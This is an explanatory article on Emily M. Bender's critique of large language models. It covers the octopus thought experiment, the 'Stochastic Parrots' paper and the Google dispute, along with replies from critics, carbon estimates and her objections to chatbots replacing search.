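# Emily M. Bender's critique of language models, AI hype and warnings of existential risk

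## Who is Emily M. Bender, and how did she become a critic of AI?

Emily M. Bender is an American linguist and a professor at the University of Washington in Seattle. She works in computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. Since about 2020, she has been one of the most prominent critics of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bender argues that these systems produce text without understanding it, that "artificial intelligence" (AI) is a marketing term, and that talk of machines wiping out humanity distracts from harm that companies are already doing.

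She has kept to that last point as the technology has changed. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), a Seattle television report on the November day when the AI company Anthropic made its stock-market debut, Bender called on regulators to attend to "the real harms", meaning harm to the environment, labor, education and health care. TIME put her on its 2023 list of notable people in AI, but noted that she does not consider herself an AI researcher. She is a linguist first, and her objection to chatbots grew out of the kind of work she had done for about twenty years before ChatGPT came out.

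### A grammar written by hand

Bender took her first linguistics course at Berkeley in 1992, according to *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile for New York Magazine. A year later she wrote a program, in longhand, that implemented a teaching assistant's analysis of a Bantu language. She earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2000 with a dissertation on sentences in African American English that leave out the verb "to be". She then looked unsuccessfully for a post in syntax or sociolinguistics, as Bender (2021) told a workshop on the future of her discipline. Her experience in grammar engineering got her a job at a start-up, YY Technologies, and in 2003 a position at the University of Washington, where she launched a master's program in computational linguistics two years later.

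In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), Bender described grammar engineering as "basically getting computers to diagram sentences". Linguists write out the rules of a language by hand, in a form that a machine can apply. One English grammar that Bender and her colleagues drew on had 140,000 lines of code and took more than sixteen person-years of labor, according to her 2007 lecture to computer science students, *Computational Linguistics*. Much of that work can be reused for other languages, which is the idea behind her main research project, the LinGO Grammar Matrix. She presented it with Dan Flickinger and Stephan Oepen in 2002. According to the University of Washington's *LinGO Grammar Matrix*, the kit has a common core, based on grammars of English, German and Japanese, and a system that takes a linguist's description of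 a new language and produces a small working grammar.

The lecture has a handy example, the sentence "Kim gave a book to Sandy". The grammar pairs this string of words with a representation of its meaning:

`past(e), give(e, x, y, z), book(y), name(x, 'Kim'), name(z, 'Sandy')`

Here *e* is a past event in which *x*, named Kim, gives *y*, a book, to *z*, named Sandy. A parser, the program that applies the grammar, builds this formula from the words. The dictionary entry for "gave" supplies the past tense and the giving relation, which has three open slots. The entry for "Kim" supplies a name. The rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase then puts Kim in the giver's slot. The same grammar can also produce sentences from the formula. "This is the book that Kim gave Sandy" has a different word order, but the giver, gift and recipient are the same. A system that looked only at word order would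 need some other way to identify them.

Bender told the students that the formula has no connection to knowledge of the world and does not define its words. She joked on a slide that in such a system the meaning of life is *life′*. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a book from a brick, so a grammar of this kind does not understand English either.

Still, someone who builds these mappings has reason to keep form, the observable marks and sounds of language, apart from meaning, because the work consists of getting from one to the other. Most readers never notice the difference because, in a language they know well, they take in both at once. Bender told the Carnegie Council's interviewer that the difference becomes clear when one studies a language in an unfamiliar script, because the learner can tell that the marks mean something but not what they mean. She also distinguishes the meaning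 of sentences from what linguists call communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about. Listeners work out that intent from the words, what they know of the speaker, and what they suppose the two of them share. On her account, readers therefore have to imagine a mind behind a text to interpret it, and when the text comes from a chatbot, they must then remind themselves that there is no mind there.

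### Name the language, describe the speakers

Bender's first public quarrel with her field was about English. In the late 2000s, some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of engineering that builds language technology, were claiming that a system without hand-coded linguistic rules was "language independent". She tells the story in a 2019 essay in The Gradient, *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*. She answered at a 2009 workshop that researchers who tune their methods year after year on English test sets cannot know whether those methods suit language in general or only English. English is an unrepresentative sample, with rigid word order, few inflected forms, spaces between words and an enormous supply of digitized text. By Sabrina Mielke's count, which the essay reproduces, 90 percent of the papers at the 2016 meeting of the Association for Computational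 Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, dealt with English.

In 2011 Bender proposed in print that authors name the language they study, "even if it's English". Few people noticed until the spring of 2019, when four colleagues independently named the principle after her, and it became known as the Bender Rule. In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel and colleagues (2022) measured how many papers followed the rule, labeling nearly 1,000 by hand and using classifiers for the rest of their collection. At LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, 80 to 90 percent of papers complied, compared with 60 to 70 percent at ACL. The rates changed little over the years, except for a rise at ACL in 2020 that may be partly due to Bender's essay.

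Weil reports that in 2016 Bender resolved to take a small political action every day, and began reading and sharing the work of Black women who were criticizing AI, including Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Broussard. Her next demand on the field was more political. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) asked researchers to publish a description of the people who produced and labeled each dataset. (Batya Friedman, a colleague at the university's Information School, studies how human values enter into design.) A data statement gives the reason for choosing the texts, the variety of the language, and the speakers' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and social class. It includes similar details about the annotators who labeled the data, since their backgrounds affect how they interpret it. Anyone who reuses the dataset would include a summary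 of 60 to 100 words.

The case for this is partly scientific, since a result obtained from one population may not hold for another, and partly ethical. Bender and Friedman cite a program for judging the sentiment of reviews that marked Mexican restaurants down relative to others with similar star ratings. Nobody had intended this, but the program had learned its associations from web text in which the word "Mexican" often appeared in negative contexts. A data statement would not have removed the bias, but it would have shown users where to look. Bender and Friedman concede that precise information about the writers may not exist for text collected from the web, which is the kind of text that developers of large language models went on to use. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) concluded that developers should select and document their data "rather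 than ingesting everything on the web".

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

Bender has no objection to language models as such. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and for decades the models did an unglamorous job inside other software. A speech recognizer, for instance, cannot tell from sound alone whether someone said "recognize speech" or "wreck a nice beach". A language model built from a large body of text can report which string is more likely. In her 2007 lecture Bender described statistical models as the usual stand-in for the common sense with which people choose among the possible readings of a sentence. ("Have that report on my desk by Friday" has 32 of them, it turns out.)

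In slides for a talk to physicians, Bender wrote that the older systems answered "Which string is more plausible?", while the new ones answer "What word comes next?" To train such a model, engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, set at random. They have it predict each piece of a text from the pieces before it, and after each batch they adjust the numbers slightly so that the pieces that actually came next would have scored higher. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of text. No one writes in rules of grammar or facts about books, and in this respect the method is the opposite of the Grammar Matrix. To produce text, the software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

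The resulting model continues documents, so developers train it further to answer questions, first on sample conversations and then on human judgments. People compare or rate answers, and the developers adjust the model's numbers to favor the kind that people preferred. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers of recent models also train them extensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a test, so "a system trained on text" no longer fully describes a chatbot. When Bender mentions the tuning stage, she usually does so to talk about the workers. Weil writes that people in Kenya read and tagged extremely disturbing material for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about $2 an hour.

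### The dispute at Google

Until the end of 2020, few people besides specialists knew about this. Bender then became famous because of a personnel dispute at a company where she did not work.

Two of Bender's co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team. Bender and her co-authors belong firmly to the research community usually called "AI ethics," which is known for its work on present harms, such as discrimination and the treatment of workers. It overlaps with the "AI safety" community, which is known for its work on loss of control over AI systems and on catastrophe, and some people work in both.

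The paper surveys what researchers had already found about the costs and biases of very large models, and reports no experiment of its own. Google staff need the company's approval to publish. According to Weil, Google approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to remove their names. Several did, but Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020. Mitchell, a former student of Bender's, stayed on the author list as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", to mark "a group of authors who got erased". She lost her job in February 2021. Both women regard the loss of their jobs as retaliation.

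Google gave a different account. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, wrote to staff in December 2020 that Google had received the paper for review one day before the conference deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that it did not meet the company's standard for publication because it ignored relevant research. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work that made them much more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias without considering recent work on reducing it. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone whom managers had consulted about the paper, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru answered that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Google said that Mitchell had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents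 and other employees' private data off its systems.

Referees routinely raise objections like Dean's to a paper's content, and authors usually respond by adding a few paragraphs. Such objections would more easily explain a request for revisions than an order to take names off the paper. The deadline is a better argument, although Gebru's colleagues replied that Google seldom enforced it. The charge against Mitchell is about her conduct and doesn't affect whether the paper was sound.

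Whatever its reasons, Google gave a literature survey a worldwide audience before it was published. Bender keeps a list, the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots*, in which the earliest press coverage is dated December 3, 2020, three months before she and her co-authors presented the paper. Unlike the two Google researchers, Bender had tenure, and when colleagues praised her for speaking out, she wrote to them, "I mean, what's tenure for, after all?" The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread well beyond her allies. In December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman applied it to himself and everybody else. Bender took this as reducing people to the level of the machine.

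### Public work since 2020

Much of Bender's work since then has been for the general public. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna, a former member of Google's Ethical AI team, present the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in which they read inflated claims about AI aloud and criticize them in detail. The accompanying newsletter of the same name also covers local matters, such as the software that handles emergency calls in Seattle. Their book, *The AI Con*, applies the same skepticism to the industry as a whole. The University of Washington's *Media* lists excerpts from it in outlets including Literary Hub and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

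The members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) elected Bender to its leadership in 2021, and she was president in 2024, when many of them were building the systems she criticizes. She called her presidential address "ACL Is Not an AI Conference". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), a lecture at her own university, she urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she declines to define the term, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

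The table below gives the main dates. The dates of the congressional hearing, the presidential address and the Katz lecture come from *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs* (University of Washington), Bender's own list of her talks.

| Date | Work or event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | "Climbing towards NLU", with Alexander Koller, the paper with the octopus that learns to imitate messages it cannot understand |
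| March 2021 | "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", with Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major |
| 2022 | Start of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, with Alex Hanna |
| Early 2023 | Weil's profile in New York Magazine |
| October 2023 | Hearing on AI risk management before two congressional subcommittees |
| August 2024 | Presidential address to the ACL, Bangkok |
| May 2025 | *The AI Con*, with Hanna |
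| February 2026 | Katz Distinguished Lecture, University of Washington |
| June 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence", in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society |

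## Can a system trained only on text learn what words mean?

In the late 2010s, Bender repeatedly argued on Twitter with people who claimed that language models such as Google's BERT understood language. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, suggested settling the dispute by presenting her side in a peer-reviewed paper. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the paper "did not put an end to it."

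Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. On their account, neither a larger model nor more text would change this.

### The argument

Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intent. Let *E* be the expressions of a language and *I* the communicative intents of its speakers. Meaning is then the relation

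`M ⊆ E × I`

which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where a speaker can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. The same words can go with many intents, since "It's cold in here" may be a complaint or a request to shut the window. Listeners start from the conventional meaning, the part that stays constant whenever anyone uses the expression. Bender and Koller write this as another relation, `C ⊆ E × S`, between expressions and standing meanings. Knowing the language gets a listener from *e* to *s*, but not all the way to *i*. One of their examples is "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." Nothing in the rules of English tells anyone to slip a hand inside a coat.

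The argument then goes as follows:

1. Communicative intents are about something outside language. It may be the physical world, an abstract one such as a bank account, or a world the speaker has made up. Standing meanings also need a link to something outside language, such as a way to test whether a sentence is true.
2. A language model's training data consists of expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out *M* or *C*.
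4. So a system that has only expressions to learn from cannot learn meaning.

The argument rests almost entirely on the claim that expressions alone carry too little information for a system to learn what they mean. Research on children suggests that they need more than listening, which counters the natural objection that they learn meaning from speech alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin broadcasts. Toddlers pick up a new word when they and the speaker are focused on the same thing, but not when the voice comes from behind a screen.

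### An octopus, some Java and a library in Bangkok

The paper is best known for a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first. But it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

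At first A notices nothing, because she and B mostly exchanged small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks B for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that these words appear in the same kind of message as "nail" and "mango", so it sends something B often said in reply to such messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be content with this, but only because she reads meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller write that, if the bear did not eat her first, A would now discover that O had deceived her.

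The philosopher John Searle had told a similar story in 1980, about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle granted that the answers would be perfect but denied that the man understood them. Bender and Koller make a riskier claim, because people can check it. They say a learner with access only to form will eventually give wrong answers.

Bender and Koller also give two less dramatic examples. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but is never shown what any program does when it runs. It is then asked for the output of a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on unlabeled photographs, then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are "ridiculous" and unfair, and their point is that the tests are unfair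 because of what the training data leaves out.

In 2023 Bender posed a version of the octopus's problem with a person in its place. The person has free access to the National Library of Thailand and unlimited time, but knows no Thai, and someone has removed every book with pictures or with text in another language. Bender asks whether the person could learn to understand Thai. People tend to propose tricks, such as looking for a translation of a novel they know. Bender answers that such tricks bring in knowledge from outside the texts. The person might recognize the periodic table by its shape, for example, but only because she had already learned some chemistry.

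### The mind that readers supply

Bender argues that chatbots, like the octopus, understand nothing, and that many users think otherwise because readers imagine a mind behind any text. In her encyclopedia article, she traces this effect back to ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed a short list of rules. It turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", and if the user typed "everybody" it could ask "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions, because one party in such a conversation needs to know almost nothing. He expected anyone who saw the rules to lose the illusion that ELIZA understood them. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed, and psychologists talked about using the program to bring therapy to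 more people.

In the best-known recent case, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post in June 2022 that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, was sentient. LaMDA had produced text about a fear of being switched off. Google said the evidence did not support his claim and later fired him. Bender told the newspaper that machines can now produce words mindlessly, but people have not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them.

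Readers' tendency to imagine a mind behind text is a good reason to distrust one's impressions of a chatbot. But it is not evidence that the chatbot fails to understand, because readers would imagine a mind either way, just as they do with a letter from a friend. The tendency also cannot explain some successes, such as when a model writes a program that runs and passes its tests, since that result does not depend on a reader's imagination.

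### Does meaning need anything outside the text?

Some critics reject the premise that meaning ties language to something outside it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people can think about things that have no referent, such as justice or an "aphid-sized accordion". Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the object it refers to. Stamps could be made of glass, exist only online, or be larger than a house, and we would still know what they were because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mostly in such relations, and text is full of them. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of color, meaning which colors lie close to which.

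Bender and Koller had partly anticipated this objection. Their definition requires a link to something outside language, but that thing may be abstract or imaginary, so "justice" is not a counterexample. They also deny that meaning can consist of relations among symbols, because that would ignore what people use language for. Still, the two sides are closer than they sound. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of what a person knows about coconuts, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Bender and Koller accept that BERT "has probably learned something about meaning", in the same sense that syntax captures something about meaning.

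Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, would say that meaning comes in degrees. His example is the *shehnai*, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has only read about it knows part of what the word means, and so does someone who has held one but never learned that musicians play it at weddings. This fits ordinary usage better than an all-or-nothing definition does. Bender can still fairly ask whether anyone should say that a system "understands" when it has only the part of meaning that comes from reading, since buyers will take the word in its full sense.

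Another reply is that speakers can borrow reference from each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes this reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. We can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has passed his name along. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. But a person who borrows a name can already refer to many other things and means to use the name as others do, and whether a model does anything comparable is disputed. According to the same survey, about half of the NLP researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

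In a 2021 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and executive at Google, cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. He called the opposite view "modality chauvinism". In her 2026 lecture, Bender objected that the comparison dehumanizes Deafblind people by likening them, because of their disability, to something that is not human. That objection is moral and does not refute his inference. The evidence in her 2020 paper provides a stronger reply. Keller learned her first word when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, a very clear case of two people attending to the same thing. Text-only training provides neither the sensation of water nor a teacher attending to it with the learner.

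### How much can a learner recover from patterns?

Julian Michael was a doctoral student at Bender's university when he wrote *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), a paper-length reply. It defends Bender and Koller against many of their critics, though Michael told Quanta that it was "eviscerating" if read between the lines. He says the octopus story illustrates what is missing from a model's training, and that people who try to refute it by getting bear advice out of a chatbot have missed the point. Bender said much the same in an online discussion at the conference.

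Michael's main challenge concerns how much meaning O is missing. Suppose O knows from the messages where every color word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, but does not know what any of those scales are. It then climbs ashore, A shows it a few examples, and it can immediately use "lavender" correctly. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender conceded that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle get a long way on the patterns. This weakens the claim from saying that text alone provides no meaning to saying that it cannot provide the last piece, which could be small.

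Michael makes the same point about Java. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller acknowledge this but say that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognize these tests. Michael doubts this, because accurately predicting what follows `assertEquals(f(x),` amounts to working out *f*(*x*), and nobody has to point that out to the model.

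Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT tested a version of this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a model from scratch on about a million random programs that steer a robot around a grid, using instructions such as "move" and "turn left". Each program came after a few examples of the grid at the start and the end, but the model never saw the grid in between. By the end of training, it wrote programs that fitted new examples 92.4 percent of the time. Jin and Rinard also trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to use the model's internal numbers to predict the robot's position and direction after each instruction. The probe grew more accurate as the model trained. To check that the probe wasn't working this out itself, they changed what the instructions meant and trained a new probe on the same model. The new probe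 did worse, which suggests that the model's numbers encoded the original meanings.

The training text included input-output examples, so by Bender and Koller's own rule this model had partial grounding, and its success does not refute them. It is evidence against their remark about the developer, since Jin and Rinard built in nothing about how to use the examples. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues had come closer to a case without grounding, with a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of the board from the model's internal states with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 26 percent for an untrained network. An observer who knows the game still has to match those internal states to a real board, which again gives the small toehold Michael described.

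### What chatbots learn from now

Bender and Koller limit their claim to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They say explicitly that their argument does not cover systems further trained on reading-comprehension questions with labeled answers. They add that meaning could conceivably be learned from text paired with photographs, or from records of conversations marked for whether they succeeded.

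Little of the impossibility proof still applies to the way companies build chatbots in 2026. Developers train the leading models on images as well as text. Human feedback is close to a conversation labeled by whether it succeeded, and rewards for checked answers work like unit tests on a huge scale. When the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers in early 2025, its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Many chatbots can also write a program, have other software run it and revise it in light of the result, which gives them a way to test guesses that the octopus lacked.

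This removes an argument that chatbots could not understand anything, but it does not prove that they do. They still do not share a physical setting with the person typing, and the research on children found that shared attention is what matters. Bender has not adjusted her conclusion to the new training. In the encyclopedia article she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "also only manipulating linguistic form", like ELIZA. In her lecture, she cites the 260 physicians who annotated 600,000 outputs for OpenAI's health chatbot as an example of hidden labor. By the standard of her 2020 paper, their judgments are information beyond form if engineers train on them.

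The paper's test questions have proved poor predictions of what language models could not do. In 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Within months of the paper's publication, the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained purely to predict text. With some coaxing, he also got passable advice about the bear, where GPT-2 had suggested punching it with a stick and running to the store. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues asked models to predict the output of 800 short Python functions without running them. GPT-4, which had also been trained using human feedback, got 81 percent right when it worked through the steps. Code Llama, trained only to predict text and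 code, got a little under half right. Today's chatbots also routinely answer questions about photographs, though the paper's exemption applies to that case.

The argument still holds for reference, since a learner cannot work out from text alone which of the objects on a table is the coconut. Its prediction about behavior, that a system trained only on form would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, is much weaker. As Michael notes, the prediction is only that *some* test will expose the system, and no number of passed tests can refute that. Bender and Koller allowed a similar exception for machine translation. They wrote that if models trained without any paired translations became as accurate as the rest, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation turned out not to require understanding. With that exception, the argument cannot be used to predict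 which tasks a model will fail at, although many readers took it as a guide to this.

Bender and Sébastien Bubeck disagreed over the same gap between definition and performance when they debated in March 2025. Bubeck, then at OpenAI, was the lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports that he said understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that people can judge it only by probing a system. He advised the audience to ask whether a chatbot had helped *them* understand more. Bender answered that the claim was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence, and that producing text in response to text shows only how closely a system models its training data. They agreed that treating chatbots as people causes trouble.

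Bubeck's test is too easy, since a good textbook would pass it. Bender's demand is reasonable, and she added the condition that companies must not hide the data needed to check such claims. The makers of the leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model worked out a right answer or memorized it. Proofs of previously unproved theorems, such as those AI systems produced in 2026, are an exception because there was no earlier proof to memorize.

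## What harms does Bender attribute to language models, and what does she want done?

In 2021 Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and McMillan-Major argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" that AI companies were collecting too much text to know what was in it. The companies now also keep their training data secret. When the paper came out, Google had just announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. "Stochastic Parrots" called for the field to weigh the costs before building anything larger.

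### The case against size

Bender and colleagues start with the energy and money that large language models require. They cite an estimate that training one translation model released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also cite an estimate that a tiny improvement in English-to-German translation, 0.1 points on a standard scale, cost about $150,000 in computing. Few universities can pay such sums. The people harmed by the environmental damage also tend not to benefit from the models. The Maldives, for example, will probably be under water by 2100, and nobody was building large models for speakers of Dhivehi, the national language.

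Even a huge sample of the web represents only the people who post there. OpenAI chose the pages for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up at most 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors. Cleaning the data can narrow it further. For one widely used collection, engineers threw out every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words. Bender and her co-authors argue that this removed not only pornography but also pages by and for LGBTQ people. A model trained on what remains will repeat the views that dominate the web, and may go on repeating them after society's views have changed, a risk they call "value lock".

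Documentation would at least reveal such gaps. But a developer can end up with a dataset that is undocumented and too big to document afterwards, which Bender and her co-authors call "documentation debt". They propose that developers budget for documentation first and collect only as much text as the budget covers.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that fluent text can mislead readers because they habitually imagine a mind behind any text. The paper takes its title from its definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution.) Nobody is accountable for the truth of such a system's output, but readers treat it as if someone were. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian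 man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police might have been suspicious of the software if its translation had been less fluent.

Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, criticized the paper in January 2021, before the conference. He thought the paper was wrong to focus on the size of models, because most of the dangers it describes have little to do with size. A small model trained on bigoted text will produce bigoted text too. He also objected that the paper presented a political position, that models should reflect language as it ought to be, as if no one could reasonably disagree. Someone might want a model of how people really write, for instance to study or detect racism.

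Goldberg was right about bias, though energy use and the difficulty of documentation do grow with size. His second objection is somewhat weaker now that companies sell chatbots to the public. A model for studying hate speech should contain hate speech, but such a model would be unsuitable for answering customers. Developers now tune their products heavily toward chosen values, so they have accepted that somebody must choose those values. But the companies choose them, rather than the communities that Bender and her co-authors had in mind.

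In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released a dataset of 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and documented its sources and filters, which showed that more documentation is possible than the paper suggests. This documentation contains much less than a data statement, since it does not describe the people who wrote the text, but the makers of the leading models publish nothing comparable.

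### The carbon figure

The 284 tonnes came from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues. It was an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of designs for a network. Researchers need to run such a search only once. In April 2021, a month after the "Stochastic Parrots" conference, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search, so they could check how it was done. It had used a small stand-in for the full model, on efficient chips in an efficient data center. They cut the estimate by a factor of 88, to 3.2 tonnes after allowing for Google's purchases of clean energy. That is less than three passengers' share of the emissions from a round-trip flight between San Francisco and New York.

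Bender and her co-authors could not have known this, and they had cited the best published figure. Still, the figure was wrong, and it did not describe the training of a large language model. Patterson and colleagues later calculated 47 tonnes for training Google's T5 and 552 for GPT-3, which is more than the figure the paper cited.

Training is also only part of the total. In simplified form, the correction gives the footprint of a model as:

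`(training energy + queries × energy per query) × CO2 per unit of energy`

When few people used large models directly, public debate focused mostly on the energy used to train them. With hundreds of millions of users, answering prompts can easily use more energy than training, as the 2021 paper had warned. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. But OpenAI was then receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If each used as much as Google's, ChatGPT would use as much electricity in a little over two days as it took to train GPT-3.

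The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected their use to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI. Using a chatbot therefore adds very little to one person's footprint, and Bender's environmental argument is much stronger as a case against building data centers than as a case against individual use.

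### What became of the parrot

Altman replied in December 2022, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" (quoted in Tyson's *LLM?*). A year later the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year, ahead of "ChatGPT". More than 8,000 publications had cited the stochastic parrots paper by the time of *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender by education researchers.

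Bender has some regrets about the phrase "stochastic parrots". She told interviewers that the paper used the image of the bird, but that the metaphor would be better based on the verb "to parrot", since real parrots surely have inner lives. She also disliked that enthusiasts took the phrase as an insult to the machines and then began using it to insult people. She added that she and her co-authors felt unsure of their case when they wrote the paper in late 2020, because most language models were still components of other software and hardly anyone used one to write text.

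In 2026 Bender and Mitchell tried to narrow the meaning of "stochastic parrot". Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June that the phrase described language models and not all of AI, and Mitchell published an essay whose title begins "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". Mitchell separates the language model from the larger systems that companies build around it. This matches the 2021 paper, which defines a language model as narrowly as the octopus paper does. It fits less well with how Bender talks. In the 2025 interview she called the AI summaries at the top of Google's results "a stochastic parrot thing", though they come from a system that first searches the web.

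*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". One is that a language model merely stores which words tend to follow which. This was true of the models of 2010, but evidence of internal representations in newer models refutes it. Another is that using language means being answerable for what one says. Better software cannot refute this claim, because it is about who takes responsibility. The essay objects that critics who lose the argument over one claim can move to another without admitting it.

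Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, also puts responsibility at the center in *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026), a friendly line-by-line reading. He takes "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intent or accountability. He has most trouble with the paper's statement that the text does not rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies spend a great deal on adjusting the text to an imagined reader. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he writes that he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agents, which are language models that operate other software.

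Bender's argument about responsibility is the one worth keeping, because it does not depend on whether a model understands anything and it explains most of the harms she has added to her list since 2021.

### Chatbots in place of search

In 2021 a group at Google proposed replacing the search engine's list of links with a language model that answers questions directly. Bender and Chirag Shah, who studies information retrieval at her university, argued against this in 2022 because a language model makes things up and hides where its answers came from. Someone who gets a list of links when searching for club foot treatments can see whether the advice comes from a hospital or a less reliable source, and can learn to ask a better question. Bender has said that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, because it would cut this process short.

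Bender thinks better data alone would not solve the problem. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, she gave the example of a 2021 Google result that answered a question about seizures with a list of actions. The source, a university hospital, had told readers *not* to take those actions.

Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. She compared a chatbot to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers. Results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in fall 2026 count both for and against her claim. Its test of factual recall takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate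 was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 and 4 percent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

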